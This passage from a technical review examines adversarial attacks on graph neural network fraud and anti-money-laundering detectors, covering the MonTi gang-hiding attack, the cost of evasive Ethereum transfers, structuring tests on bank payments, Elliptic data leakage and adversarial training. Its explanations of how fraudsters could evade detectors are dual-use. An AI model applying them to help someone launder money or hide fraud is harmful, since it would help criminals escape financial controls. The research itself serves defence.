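Frankart and colleagues say the cost is negligible next to the proceeds of the fraud, and a rough calculation supports them. An Ethereum fee is the amount of computation, measured in units called gas, multiplied by the price per unit. A plain transfer uses 21,000 units. At an assumed price of 20 billionths of an ether per unit, the fee is 0.00042 ether, or $1.26 if an ether is worth $3,000, so three transfers would cost $3.78. Fees rise when the network is busy, but even at ten times that gas price, three transfers would cost less than $40.

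A fraudster who pays another account of their own loses only the fee, but creates a visible link between the two accounts. Paying a stranger avoids that link but loses the amount sent. At a bank, the main obstacle would be getting accounts to use. A new account needs a customer who can pass identity checks, and an accomplice who lends an account may want a commission and could talk to the police.

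### Hiding a gang without access to the detector

*Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* presents MonTi, an attack that adds nodes to a graph to make a gang's existing fraudulent nodes look harmless to the detector. The attacker sees the graph and some of the labels, and trains a substitute detector on them to learn how to add the nodes, so the attack needs no gradients from the real detector.

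For each gang, MonTi selects nearby nodes as possible contacts. A transformer then processes the gang, the contacts and the new nodes together. It generates the features and connections of all the new nodes at once, so that they can complement each other. Every new node gets at least one connection to a gang member, and the remaining connections are the ones the transformer scores highest, so some new nodes may have many more connections than others.

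If $z_{\text{fraud}}$ and $z_{\text{benign}}$ are the substitute's scores for a gang member, training tries to reduce the average over the gang of

$$\max\big(z_{\text{fraud}} - z_{\text{benign}},\ 0\big)$$

A member with a margin of 2 contributes 2, while one that the substitute model already misclassifies contributes 0, so MonTi gains nothing by making a misclassified member look even more innocent.

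Choi, Kim and Whang tested MonTi on three real graphs. In the news graph, two articles are connected if several users shared both, and a gang is a set of fake articles shared by the same user. In the review graph, a gang is a set of fake Yelp reviews written by one user, or about one product within a month. The third graph contains medical insurance claims from an unnamed company, whose experts helped identify the gangs. The table shows the percentage of gang members that each detector misclassified before and after the attack, when the attacker's substitute was the same type as the detector.

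| Detector | News | Reviews | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 47 → 93 | 87 → 92 | 28 → 99 |
| GraphSAGE | 26 → 97 | 44 → 65 | 14 → 61 |
| GAT | 11 → 94 | 35 → 93 | 17 → 100 |
| CARE-GNN | 48 → 90 | 30 → 32 | 16 → 27 |
| PC-GNN | 56 → 90 | 59 → 70 | 16 → 21 |
| GAGA | 22 → 47 | 28 → 38 | 16 → 35 |

The top three are general-purpose GNNs. GCN averages over neighbours with fixed weights, and GAT is the predecessor of GATv2. The other three were built to detect fraudsters who surround themselves with honest contacts, and they resisted the attack much better on reviews and claims. On news, only GAGA still caught more than half of the fake articles.

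The attacker did not need a substitute of the same type as the target detector. When GCN was the substitute for all three specialised detectors, the attack's success rate on the news data fell by at most six percentage points. On the review data, using GCN raised the share misclassified from 32% to 56% for CARE-GNN and from 70% to 94% for PC-GNN. Chen and colleagues similarly found that edits guided by feedback from decision trees damaged a GNN more than edits guided by feedback from a GNN.

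Frankart and colleagues, however, found that their attacks transferred poorly between architectures, so they suggest combining several detectors. The number of additions may explain the disagreement. Two or three payments chosen to exploit one model's gradients may have little effect on another model, while dozens of new nodes change the graph around a gang enough to mislead several models.

### The size of MonTi's budget

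MonTi adds far more than two or three items per gang:

| Average | News | Reviews | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gang members in the test data | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| New nodes | 52 | 25 | 19 |
| New connections | 2,356 | 2,120 | 130 |

The 2,356 connections are only 0.06% of those in the news graph, but they amount to roughly 200 for each fake article in the gang. If every connection were an Ethereum transfer at $1.26, hiding a gang of 12 would cost about $3,000 in fees, and the insurance budget would cost about $160. Neither sum would deter a large fraud, but thousands of payments between new accounts and one group would be much easier to notice than three payments.

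Choi, Kim and Whang conclude that detectors are especially vulnerable to large gangs. On the news dataset, with GCN as the substitute model, CARE-GNN's misclassification rate rose from 48% to 59% for the smallest group of gangs and from 55% to 99% for the largest. However, the paper measures a gang's size by counting its members and all their direct neighbours, and the attack adds more nodes as that count grows. It added one node for each gang in the smallest group and at least 50 for each gang in the largest. The extra nodes could account for much of the difference between the groups.

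They also replaced parts of MonTi with random choices, again on the news data. CARE-GNN's misclassification rate was 48% without an attack and 89% under the full attack. It was still 80% when the new nodes had random connections, and 78% when they had learned connections but features copied from randomly chosen real nodes, so much of the harm to this detector came simply from surrounding a gang with new nodes. GAGA's rate rose from 22% without an attack to 44% under the full attack, but only to 26% with copied features, so the attack on GAGA depended mostly on the features MonTi generated for the new nodes.

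### Whether sampling makes GraphSAGE robust

Frankart and colleagues suggest that GraphSAGE resists their attack because sampling neighbours gives it "inherently more stable decision boundaries" than attention does. There is some sense in this. If an account has 100 neighbours, gains three more, and the model uses a random ten, there is a 73% chance that none of the new ones is among them:

$$\frac{93 \times 92 \times 91}{103 \times 102 \times 101} \approx 0.73$$

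But sampling protects only accounts with many neighbours. If an account has seven neighbours and gains three, a model that samples up to ten will use all of them. Many programs sample only during training and use every neighbour when they score an account, so their sampling can't dilute an attack at all.

The way GraphSAGE combines neighbours may be more important. Its usual version takes a plain average, so three new neighbours next to 20 old ones have 3/23, or 13%, of the influence. Attention computes a score $a_u$ for each neighbour $u$ and gives it the weight

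$$\frac{e^{a_u}}{\sum_w e^{a_w}}$$

where the sum runs over all neighbours. If the old neighbours have a score of 0 and the attacker can create three with a score of 3, the new ones have 75% of the influence. An attacker can exploit this even if the model never samples. An average has weaknesses of its own, because a neighbour with extreme features can shift it a long way.

MonTi's results allow a partial check with GAT in place of GATv2. Assume that the attack doesn't help a detector find any gang member it missed before. Among the members that each detector originally caught, MonTi then hid these shares:

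| Detector | News | Reviews | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 96% | 38% | 55% |
| GAT | 94% | 90% | 100% |

GraphSAGE did much better than GAT on reviews and claims, which matches the ranking Frankart and colleagues found. On news it did no better than GAT and failed almost completely, even though 52 new nodes could make up at most about a tenth of the direct neighbours of an average article, which has 469 connections. GraphSAGE's robustness therefore depends at least on the data, the budget and how freely the attacker can choose features, and is not inherent to the architecture.

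GraphSAGE also gives separate weights to a node's own features and to the summary of its neighbours, so training can make it rely mainly on the node itself. That might work well on a blockchain. In *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (Maganti, 2026), a random forest that used only each transaction's features reached an F1 score of 0.821 on the Elliptic Bitcoin data and beat every GNN, the best of which was GraphSAGE. Adding new neighbours has little effect on a model that gives neighbours little weight. Such a model would be less protected if the attacker's payments also changed the account's own features, as they do in the experiments on Ethereum.

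Part of the gap may come from the attack. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* argues that realistic estimates of robustness need attacks adapted to each architecture. If a model draws a new random sample for every calculation, its gradients are noisy, and an attack that follows them may miss weaknesses that a search averaging over many samples would find. The 85.2% figure measures resistance to only one attack, and a better attack could lower it.

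Testing the same model with and without sampling would show how much sampling contributes to robustness. Comparing GraphSAGE with GATv2 can't isolate this effect, because they also weight neighbours differently. The AMLWorld models of Egressy and colleagues already sample about 100 neighbours per step, so they should be fairly robust if sampling is what matters. However, most accounts have far fewer than 100 neighbours to sample from.

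### From fake reviews to payments

MonTi's threat model fits a public blockchain fairly well. Anyone can download the transaction graph, some fraud labels are public, and a fraudster can train a substitute model on both. The threat model fits a bank less well, because customers can't see the bank's transaction graph. The substitute models also benefited from many labels, since Choi, Kim and Whang used 40% of the nodes for training in the news and review datasets and 10% in the claims data.

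The edits carry over less well to payment data. MonTi's graphs are undirected and have at most one connection between two nodes, so they leave out who paid whom, how often and when. A new account can send money to a stranger but can't make the stranger send money back. Adding a connection in MonTi also requires no funds, whereas making a payment does. Of MonTi's graphs, the insurance graph is closest to payment data in density, with about 15 connections per node. AMLWorld's Small HI has about 10 payments per account, and each payment involves two accounts. The news and review graphs have 469 and 168 connections per node.

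MonTi probably differs most from a real fraudster in how freely it can set features. In the news graph, it can set each of a new node's 768 features separately, to any value between the lowest and highest in the original data. The features of a new Ethereum account come from its transactions, so changing one usually changes several others. The test with copied features is closer to this situation, but it still gives the attacker more freedom than a real fraudster would have, because the copied features don't have to match the new node's connections. In that test, CARE-GNN was almost as exposed as before and GAGA was nearly unharmed, so the limits on a real fraudster could protect some detectors a lot and others very little.

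Fraud is also far more common in these graphs than laundering is among payments. It makes up 24% of the news articles, 15% of the reviews and 1% of the claims, while laundering makes up 0.1% of the payments in Small HI. Because laundering is so rare, a detector usually needs a high alert threshold to avoid giving investigators too many false alarms. Many illicit payments then score only slightly above the threshold, so an attacker may need to lower their scores very little.

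## What recorded transactions show about adaptation and falling accuracy

Records of real payments can show what launderers choose to do, whereas in an evasion experiment the researcher decides what the launderer knows and changes. However, investigators never learn about most laundering. The oldest documented example of adaptation is structuring, or smurfing, which is splitting a large sum into payments small enough to avoid a report or an alert. *Searching for Smurfs* (Jensen, Ferwerda and Wewer, 2023) describes how it began in the United States. A 1970 law required banks to report cash transactions above $10,000. By the mid-1980s criminals were splitting their deposits to stay below that amount, and Congress outlawed the practice in 1986.

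The $10,000 limit is public. Banks also set their own alert thresholds, which they keep secret, but some bank employees have helped criminals launder money and could have told them the thresholds.

### A test for leaked thresholds

Jensen and colleagues (*Journal of Quantitative Criminology*, 2025) tested whether launderers knew the thresholds of Spar Nord, a Danish bank with about 440,000 clients and one of Jensen's employers. They used two types of payment from 2019, about 50,000 of type A and 250,000 of type B, each with its own threshold. They don't disclose what the types or thresholds are because doing so could help launderers.

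A launderer who knows a threshold has good reason to pay just under it, because larger payments may raise alerts and much smaller ones mean more work. This would leave too many payments just below the threshold and too few just above it. Jensen and colleagues sorted the payments into bands by size, fitted a smooth curve to the bands away from the threshold, and used the curve to predict the share of payments in the bands near it. If $n_i$ is the actual share in band $i$ and $\hat n_i$ is the predicted share, the estimated amount of structuring is

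$$\zeta = \sum_{i\ \text{below}} (n_i - \hat n_i)\; +\; \sum_{i\ \text{above}} (\hat n_i - n_i)$$

Suppose the curve predicts 5.0% of payments in the band just below the threshold and 4.0% in the band just above, but the actual shares are 5.5% and 3.6%. Then $\zeta$ is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9%. To allow for chance, Jensen and colleagues recalculated $\zeta$ on 10,000 random resamples of the payments and reported structuring only if at least 95% of the results were above zero.

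They first tried the test on simulated payments, replacing 0.1% or 0.5% of them with several smaller payments below the threshold. The table gives their estimates of $\zeta$ in percent, for different numbers of bands above the threshold.

| Payments | Bands above | Simulated, no structuring | Simulated, 0.1% | Simulated, 0.5% | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 1 | −0.06 | 0.19 | 1.20 | −0.97 |
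| Type A | 2 | −0.46 | −0.15 | 1.05 | −3.22 |
| Type B | 1 | −0.02 | 0.26 | 1.25 | 0.12 |
| Type B | 2 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 1.50 | −0.27 |
| Type B | 3 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 1.88 | −0.46 |

The test always detected structuring at 0.5%. At 0.1%, it detected it in two of the three type B versions and in neither type A version. It found no structuring in the bank's real payments.

The evidence is stronger for type B than for type A. In the simulations, structuring at 0.5% raised the type A estimates by 1.3 to 1.5 points. The same increase in the real data would raise the one-band estimate from −0.97 to about 0.3 and the two-band estimate from −3.22 to about −1.7. The smooth curve seems to fit the real type A payments poorly, so the test could miss structuring that it would catch in simulated data. For type B, an increase as large as in the simulations would leave all three estimates clearly above zero.

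Spar Nord later dropped the type A threshold, which allowed a second test. If launderers had been staying below the threshold, payment sizes should have changed after its removal. Jensen and colleagues compared the last month under the threshold with the same period a year later and found no significant difference (p = 0.26). However, if volumes were similar to 2019, a month contains only about 4,000 type A payments. With samples that small, their test can detect only a gap of about 3 percentage points or more in the share of payments below some amount, so it would probably miss structuring at 0.5%.

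The main test needs no labels, so undetected laundering does not bias it in the usual way. A structured payment counts towards the surplus even if the bank never suspected it. But the test can detect launderers only if there are enough of them and they pay close to the threshold. If 0.1% of type A payments were laundering, about the rate in AMLWorld's Small HI, and launderers structured all of them, the test would probably find nothing. It would also miss launderers who stay far below the threshold to be safe.

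### Adaptation to rules that everyone knows

Evidence of adaptation is better where the rules are public. Using the same kind of test, Nershi (2025), in *How strong are international standards in practice?*, found that customers of cryptocurrency exchanges adjust the size of their transactions to stay below the threshold for screening. An earlier version, *How Strong are AML Regulations in Practice* (2024), describes the data, which come from over 60 exchanges. Some of these customers may only want privacy or less paperwork, so avoiding screening does not necessarily indicate laundering.

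*What Happens When You Can No Longer Commingle Your Dirty Cash* (2024) examines ten years of suspicious activity reports to the US Treasury's financial crime unit. Reports of structuring rose when many cash-based businesses closed in spring 2020. The paper attributes this to criminals who had been mixing illicit cash with the takings of such businesses and, after the closures, had to split their deposits instead. If so, they adapted because they had lost a way to hide cash, while the monitoring rules stayed the same.

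AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, describes a case that ended in a conviction for structuring. The investigation began when the offender tried to deposit over A$1 million in cash at once. When bank staff asked where the money came from, the offender said it was business income, stockpiled to avoid tax. The case documents deliberate avoidance of a reporting rule, but it was discovered because the offender then tried to make a single large deposit.

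Convictions and reports are a biased sample of how launderers adapt because they leave out those who avoid detection. Suppose 100 launderers use a bank that normally reports 60 of them. If 50 change their methods and escape notice, the bank will report about 30 of the other 50. A study of those reports would find fewer launderers and no sign that any had adapted.

These findings are weak evidence about whether launderers could evade a GNN. A threshold is a single number that an employee can tell a launderer, who can then stay below it without further analysis. A launderer who obtained a GNN's weights would still need the bank's transaction graph and a way to search it.

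### The Elliptic data and the closure of a dark market

Observational evidence on classifiers comes mostly from Bitcoin, whose transactions are public. Weber, Weidele and colleagues (2019), in *Anti-Money Laundering in Bitcoin*, released the Elliptic dataset, a graph of 203,769 transactions (nodes) connected by 234,355 flows of funds (edges). The blockchain analytics company Elliptic labelled 4,545 transactions illicit and 42,019 licit. The other 77% have no label.

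Each transaction's label depends on its sender. Those from scammers, ransomware groups or terrorist organisations count as illicit, while those from exchanges or miners count as licit. The illicit label therefore covers crime in general, not only laundering. It also leaves out crime that nobody has identified. In *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*, Marrinan (2026) writes that blockchain forensics firms report only what they can prove with over 99% accuracy, so they miss a large amount. Criminal transactions unusual enough to escape Elliptic's investigators have no label, so measured recall excludes them.

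The transactions fall into 49 time steps about two weeks apart, from January 2016 to October 2017. Each step is a separate graph of transactions made within three hours of one another. Weber and colleagues trained on the first 34 steps and tested on the other 15. A random forest reached an F1 score of 0.788, and a graph convolutional network (GCN), an early graph neural network, reached 0.628.

A dark market closed at step 43, around July 2017 judging by the dates. Every model that Weber and colleagues tested did poorly on the steps that followed. Even a random forest retrained after each step with the correct labels, which a real investigator would not have so soon, could not reliably detect the new illicit transactions.

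Maganti gives results for individual steps from one of several GraphSAGE models:

| Step | Illicit share of labelled transactions | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 13.6% | 83% | 0.784 |
| 38 | 14.7% | 58% | 0.510 |
| 42 | 11.1% | 36% | 0.346 |
| 43 | 1.8% | 6% | 0.016 |
| 46 | 0.3% | 1% | 0.012 |
| 49 | 11.8% | 4% | 0.027 |

This is not Maganti's best model, but the performance of the best GraphSAGE model and the random forest also collapsed after step 42. Recall had already fallen by more than half between steps 35 and 42, so the closure can't be the only cause of the decline.

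The illicit transactions after the closure must have looked different to the model. Recall was only 4% at step 49, even though the illicit share was back above its level at step 42. At a fixed threshold, recall shouldn't fall just because illicit transactions become rarer. Maganti argues that the illicit transactions became rarer but otherwise stayed much the same, because the features of all transactions in a step changed little after the closure. But most transactions are licit, so a change in the illicit ones would barely affect this comparison.

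A change in the illicit share can still cause harm by making an old threshold unsuitable. Bhatt and Sharma (2026), in *Algorithmic Compliance and Regulatory Loss in Digital Assets*, studied this on Elliptic with logistic regression, weighting a missed illicit transaction 10 or 25 times as heavily as a false alarm. Thresholds chosen on earlier data often produced nearly twice the weighted loss of the best threshold in hindsight, or more. Bhatt and Sharma attribute this more to outdated thresholds than to declining accuracy. Outdated thresholds can't explain the collapse of Maganti's GraphSAGE, whose average precision fell from 0.483 before the closure to 0.031 after it. A random ranking would score about 0.031 on the later steps, so no threshold would have helped much.

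### Why the closure was not an attack

An evasion attack targets a particular model. A market closure removes many illicit transactions at once, and the rest may come from different people with different businesses. Sellers who moved elsewhere may have changed their behaviour a great deal, but probably because of the closure rather than to evade a classifier.

An experiment can score the same payments with and without a change, but nobody can know what the same criminals would have sent after step 43 if the market had stayed open. The drop in F1 combines the effects of losing easily recognised transactions, gaining new ones and any deliberate evasion, which can't be separated with this data. F1 also fell sharply for models that ignored the graph, so changes in how transactions connect are unlikely to be the main cause.

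The closure is still relevant to robustness because it shows that a model can lose most of its accuracy within two weeks without anyone attacking it. A bank that saw such a drop could easily mistake it for evasion.

### Future information in the Elliptic features

The scores from before the closure are also in doubt. Elliptic originally kept the meaning of its features secret. Šafář, Pluskal and colleagues (2026), in *The Enemy of Reproducibility is Opacity*, matched the transactions to the public blockchain and worked out what over 90% of the features measure. They found that information about the test period had leaked into the training data.

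The most serious leak is in the features that describe Bitcoin addresses. Weber and colleagues describe 94 features as local to a transaction, but only the first 21 describe the transaction itself. Most of the others summarise the addresses that take part in it, such as how much each has received and how many payments it has made. Elliptic calculated these totals once, at block 575,059, which is about 87,000 blocks, or roughly 20 months, after the last transaction in the dataset. If an address had made 3 payments by the time of a transaction in 2016 and 40 by the time of the calculation, the feature is based on 40, a number that an investigator in 2016 could not have known.

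The totals also identify the address, because they are the same for every transaction that involves it, in both the training and test periods. Since the label depends on who controls the sending addresses, a model can learn that a certain set of totals means "illicit" and recognise the same address later. It would then score well even if it could not detect new criminals.

A smaller leak comes from scaling the features with averages over the whole dataset, including the test period. Maganti found that this changed a random forest's F1 by only 0.003. Šafář and colleagues do not measure how much the other leaks inflate published scores, but their findings contradict Bhatt and Sharma's statement that the features contain no information from after each transaction's time step.

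Each time step is cut off from the others, which also causes a problem for GNNs. Many transactions lack some of the earlier transactions that funded them, and some appear to have no source of funds at all. An attack that edits this graph therefore changes an incomplete record of where the money went.

### The effect of a time-ordered test

Elliptic++, which Elmougy and Liu released in 2023, extends the data from transactions to addresses. It has more than 822,000 addresses. About 265,000 are labeled, including 14,266 labeled illicit. A random forest reached an F1 score of about 0.85 on it, but the training and test addresses came from the same periods.

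Liang, Trimborn and van Giersbergen (2026), in *Revisiting Elliptic++ for Bitcoin Forensics*, repeated this test and then removed future information in two steps. They first put every address that appeared after March 2017 in the test set and trained only on earlier ones. They then recalculated the features so that training addresses included no later activity. These are the F1 scores for illicit addresses:

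| Test | Random forest | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Original split and features | 0.846 | 0.110 |
| Time-ordered split, original features | 0.257 | 0.288 |
| Time-ordered split, recalculated features | 0.291 | 0.285 |

The time-ordered split accounts for the whole fall. Recalculating the features changed their values for only 1.45% of training addresses, and the random forest's score rose slightly. With the original features, F1 varied by about 0.035 between training runs, so the rise could be due to chance.

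The fall from 0.846 to 0.291 reflects more than leakage, because the later test period includes the closure of the dark market, which would have made the task harder even for a model with no leaks. A change in the illicit share does not explain the fall, since the share was nearly the same in both periods (5.4% and 5.3%). Liang and colleagues kept the models' default settings, so a tuned model might do better than 0.291. But the original score is clearly a poor measure of how well a model would detect future criminals, and the random forest's large lead over logistic regression was an artefact of the test.

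Li and Laux (2026), in *Directed-Hypergraph Analytics and Fragility Testing for Anti-Money Laundering*, acknowledge Šafář and colleagues' audit but report that information about the graph does help on Elliptic++. Adding sixteen features that describe an address's position in the network and the groups of addresses that transact together substantially raised the recall and F1 of their best model, while precision stayed high. However, they added these to the original address features, which summarise each address's whole history in the dataset, so their result is good evidence for the value of the graph only if the gain also holds for addresses that first appear after the training period. Liang and colleagues report that Khaleghpour and McKinney (2026), working on the original Elliptic data, found no gain in average precision from adding graph features that use only past information.

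### When random connections beat real ones

Maganti tested the value of the Elliptic graph more directly by training GraphSAGE with the real edges, with the same number of edges between random transactions, and with no edges. Over ten training runs each, the average F1 was 0.290 with the real edges, 0.380 with the random ones and 0.316 with none. Before rounding, the average with random edges was 0.089 higher than with real ones.

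Maganti's explanation is that illicit transactions often connect to licit ones, such as payments to exchanges. Averaging over these neighbours makes an illicit transaction look more like a licit one. Random edges don't have this consistent bias, and the noise they add may keep the model from memorising the training data.

The result probably doesn't hold for GraphSAGE in general. Maganti describes these models as inductive, meaning they did not see the test period during training. But the score of 0.290 is almost the same as the 0.294 of another GraphSAGE model that saw the test graph, and far below the 0.689 of one trained strictly on the earlier steps. No random-edge result exists for that stricter setup, where GraphSAGE clearly beat a neural network without edges, which scored 0.549.

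No edge in Elliptic connects two time steps, so Maganti can't be right to attribute part of the gap between 0.294 and 0.689 to messages that pass between the training and test periods. Batch normalisation is a more likely cause, because it rescales the numbers inside the network using averages over all the transactions it processes. Maganti also used F1 on the test period to decide when to stop training, so even the stricter scores benefit from test labels.

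A fairer comparison used two networks of the same size, one with edges and one without, and trained a random forest only on the features each network had learned. The forest reached an F1 of 0.684 with edges and 0.649 without, so the graph added 3.5 points. With the original features alone, it reached 0.823. Those features include summaries of neighbouring transactions, and adding these summaries raised the F1 of Weber and colleagues' random forest from 0.694 to 0.788. Information about neighbours therefore seems useful on Elliptic, but a GNN adds little to the summaries already in the dataset.

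### What this means for measuring robustness

An attacker who edits the graph does not affect a model that ignores it. Suppose one model ignores connections and has a PR-AUC of 0.50 before and after an attack, while another uses them and falls from 0.70 to 0.60. The second model loses 14% of its PR-AUC but still detects laundering better, so ranking the models by relative loss alone would favour the worse one. If random edges really do improve a model, an attack that scrambled its graph might appear to help it.

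The random forest might also be less robust than it looks. On Elliptic, it never sees the edges, but some of its features summarise neighbouring transactions and addresses, and these would change if the money took a different route. An experiment that edits only the edges leaves those features unchanged, so it would miss this effect and show no drop in performance.

A score inflated by data leakage is a poor baseline for a stress test because part of it comes from information the model would not have in use. If an attack moves money through new addresses, the model can no longer benefit from recognising old ones, and its score falls sharply. Much of that fall is the loss of an advantage the model would never have had against new criminals. An attack that changes only edges leaves the leaked features in place, and they can keep the score high even if the model has lost its real ability to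 detect crime. Because leakage can make an attack look either more or less damaging than it is, no simple correction will fix the score. The model must be measured again on data without the leak, so a basic requirement for a stress test is that the training and test sets share no future information.

None of these studies measures how often launderers evade a GNN that a bank uses. Jensen and colleagues had payment data from a bank but studied fixed thresholds, and the Elliptic studies applied their models to old Bitcoin transactions whose senders had never been screened by those models. To measure evasion, a bank would need the scores its model gave at the time, laundering cases discovered by other means, and evidence that the launderers had changed their payments to avoid alerts.

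## Adversarial training and other defences

Outsiders cannot observe how often launderers evade a bank's GNN, so researchers test defences against simulated attacks. The defence with the most evidence on transaction graphs is adversarial training, which trains a model on examples altered by an attack.

### How adversarial training works

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the model's loss $L$, a measure of its errors, low on the original graph $G$. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low on the worst graph the attacker could produce:

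$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\tilde G\,\in\,\mathcal{P}(G)}\ L\big(f_\theta(\tilde G),\, y\big)$$

Here $f_\theta(\tilde G)$ holds the model's predictions on the altered graph and $y$ the correct labels. The attacker picks the graph that makes the loss as large as possible, and the trainer picks the weights that make this worst loss as small as possible. With millions of possible rewirings, nobody can find the worst graph exactly. Heijmans and colleagues approximate it with PR-BCD, the same gradient search they use to attack finished models. Heijmans describes the training loop in the thesis:

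1. Keep the weights fixed and run the search to find the most damaging rewiring probabilities.
2. Draw an actual graph from those probabilities.
3. Calculate the loss on that graph and adjust the weights slightly to lower it.
4. Search again, because the new weights have different weaknesses.

Suppose the model gives an illicit payment a 0.9 probability of being illicit, and the attack lowers this to 0.4. The payment's cross-entropy loss rises from −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11 to −ln 0.4 ≈ 0.92. The third step changes the weights so that the altered payment scores higher, perhaps by relying less on the recipient's neighbours and more on the payment's amount.

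After ordinary training on AMLWorld, Heijmans and colleagues train the model for up to 20 more passes through the data. In each pass, the attack rewires 20% of the illicit payments in the training period, using at most 30 search steps and drawing 20 graphs. The attack in the final test searches more thoroughly, with 100 steps and 50 graphs.

### Results on patterns and payments

On the artificial patterns, Heijmans and colleagues trained models at five attack budgets and then rewired 10% of all payments in the test graph. They ran the experiment with and without the penalty on changes to short cycles, to check whether the penalty had made the attack easier to resist. The table gives the average PR-AUC over the eleven patterns, in percent.

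| Training budget | With cycle penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 80.4 | 79.5 |
| 0.5% | 87.6 | 88.1 |
| 1% | 88.1 | 88.5 |
| 2% | 88.2 | 88.7 |
| 5% | 87.9 | 88.9 |
| 10% | 87.8 | 88.7 |

The smallest budget, about 245 of 49,000 payments, gives over nine tenths of the largest gain. PR-AUC on unaltered graphs stays near 99%. Under attack, the undefended model loses about 19 points and the defended ones lose about 11, so the defence recovers less than half of the loss, although Heijmans and colleagues write that it "recovers the accuracy lost under attack".

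It is unclear why so little training is enough. The model may learn to rely less on fragile evidence whatever the size of the attack, or it may benefit from training on a slightly different graph at every step. Models trained on randomly rewired graphs would help separate these explanations, but Heijmans and colleagues report none. Because the labels describe the original graph, training also pushes the model to classify an account as part of a cycle even after the attack has broken that cycle. Some of the gain could therefore be over-robustness.

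This is less of a problem in AMLWorld, where labels depend on the source of the money. When the attacker rewired half of the illicit payments, Multi-GIN models trained at a 20% budget lost about as much PR-AUC as an undefended model lost to random rewiring. On Small HI, training at 20% protected the model better than training at 10% at every attack strength tested. PR-AUC on unaltered data rose slightly after training at 20% and fell slightly after training at 10%, by at most 1.3 points. Only one model was trained per setting, so changes this small could be due to chance or to the extra training. Heijmans and colleagues report no defended version of Multi-PNA, although the attack reduced that model's PR-AUC by about 24% on Small LI.

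The defence reduced accuracy more when the attacker could redirect any payment to any account. Training with an attack budget of 5% of all payments improved resistance to a 10% attack on all four datasets, but lowered PR-AUC on unaltered data by 2.0 to 6.5 points. On Small HI and Medium LI, the defended model did worse than the undefended one until the attack exceeded 2% of all payments. On Small HI, 2% is about 17,000 payments, more than ten times the number of illicit payments in the test period. A bank that trained against this attacker could therefore lose accuracy to guard against changes that no launderer could make. The loss is probably larger because this attack also alters the connections of ordinary customers, so the model learns to give less weight to neighbours in general.

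### The disagreement over sampling-based models

The results on Ethereum are less consistent. Frankart and colleagues found that adversarial training improved architectures with learnable aggregation by up to 53.6%, but made sampling-based models worse. It improved the models of Heijmans and colleagues, which also sample neighbours, so it doesn't always harm sampling-based models.

Part of the difference may come from how many neighbours the sampling leaves out. The AMLWorld models use up to 50 neighbours at each of two steps, and an average account in Small HI has only about 20 payments in and out, so a sample usually contains every change the attacker made. If a model draws ten neighbours for an account that had 21 and gained three, each new neighbour appears in only 42% of the samples, so the model often trains on graphs that are missing much of the attack. Noisy gradients also weaken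 the attack it trains on.

The way a model combines messages probably matters too. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, argue that the defence needs a model that can change how it uses its neighbours. A standard GCN has little freedom to do this. They recommend learnable diffusion, which gives each distance in the graph its own weight:

$$\text{output} = \mathrm{softmax}\Big(\sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k\, \hat A^{k} H\Big)$$

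$H$ holds features computed from each node alone. Multiplying it by the normalised connection matrix $\hat A$ once brings in features from direct neighbours, multiplying twice brings in features from their neighbours, and so on. If attacks make direct neighbours unreliable, training can reduce their weight, $\gamma_1$, and increase $\gamma_0$, the weight on the node's own features. On a citation network, an adversarially trained model of this kind was about four times as robust as one with standard training, measured by the loss of accuracy under attack.

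This fits the gains from learnable aggregation on Ethereum. GraphSAGE averages neighbours' messages with equal weight, so it can reduce the influence of neighbours as a group but cannot reduce that of suspicious ones alone. Multi-GIN also weights messages equally when it sums them, but each message depends partly on the payment's own features, so training can shrink the messages from some payments to almost nothing. Multi-GIN may therefore adapt more like an attention model than its equal weighting suggests.

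GraphSAGE also had less room to improve, since it already resisted 85.2% of attacks. In addition, Frankart and colleagues' attack adds transactions, which change an account's own totals and averages, while Heijmans and colleagues' attack leaves every payment's details unchanged. Training the same model against the same attack, with and without sampling, would show which of these differences matters.

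An unsuitable test can also make a defence look more effective than it is. In many graph experiments, the training data include the unaltered test nodes. Gosch and colleagues prove that a model can then be perfectly robust by storing the original graph and ignoring the attacker's changes. On the Cora citation network, they found that most of the gain in an earlier study came from self-training, in which one model labels the test nodes and a second is trained on those labels. Adversarial training without self-training could even reduce robustness. Heijmans and colleagues keep test data out of training by testing on separate pattern graphs and on later AMLWorld payments.

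### An attacker who knows about the defence

In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) surveyed 49 defences and designed a separate attack for each of seven. Most of the seven were little or no better than an undefended GCN. One of them, SVD-GCN, reduces the graph to its broad structure, which removes most of the edges that a standard attack adds. An attacker who knows this can add edges that survive the reduction. Such an attack cut SVD-GCN's accuracy to 24% in one test and 9% in another.

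Adversarial training was not among the seven defences. It has no filter to bypass. Heijmans and colleagues run a new attack on each defended model with full knowledge of its weights, but they use the same type of search in training and testing. This matters because a model can learn to produce gradients that mislead that search and still be vulnerable to another method. On AMLWorld, the loss of the model trained against attacks on 20% of the illicit payments stopped growing as the attack increased from 20% to 50%. Either real resistance or a search that no longer worked could explain this result. Mujkanovic and colleagues recommend also testing changes that fooled a related model and a search that uses no gradients, which could help to distinguish between the two explanations.

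Edits absent from training are a more practical concern. Heijmans and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained only against rewiring may remain vulnerable to changes in amounts or times. It could even become more vulnerable, because rewiring never changes how many payments an account sends. Training may therefore lead the model to rely more on that number, which a launderer can change by splitting payments. No published experiment seems to train an AML model against rewiring and then test it with intermediaries, merged accounts or new accounts.

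The training attack can also place its edits unrealistically. An attack with only a total budget can make a large share of its edits around one node, so Gosch and colleagues added a limit for each node. In their example, changing 5% of the edges in a citation network means 798 changes, while the average node has fewer than six connections. The main AMLWorld attack has no limit for each node, so part of the training may prepare the model for conspicuous hubs that a launderer would avoid.

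### What a certificate guarantees

Attacking a model can prove that it is vulnerable, but proves very little if the attack fails. A robustness certificate mathematically guarantees that a particular prediction will stay the same for every permitted change up to a stated limit. Beyond that limit, the prediction's robustness is unknown, as *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) explains.

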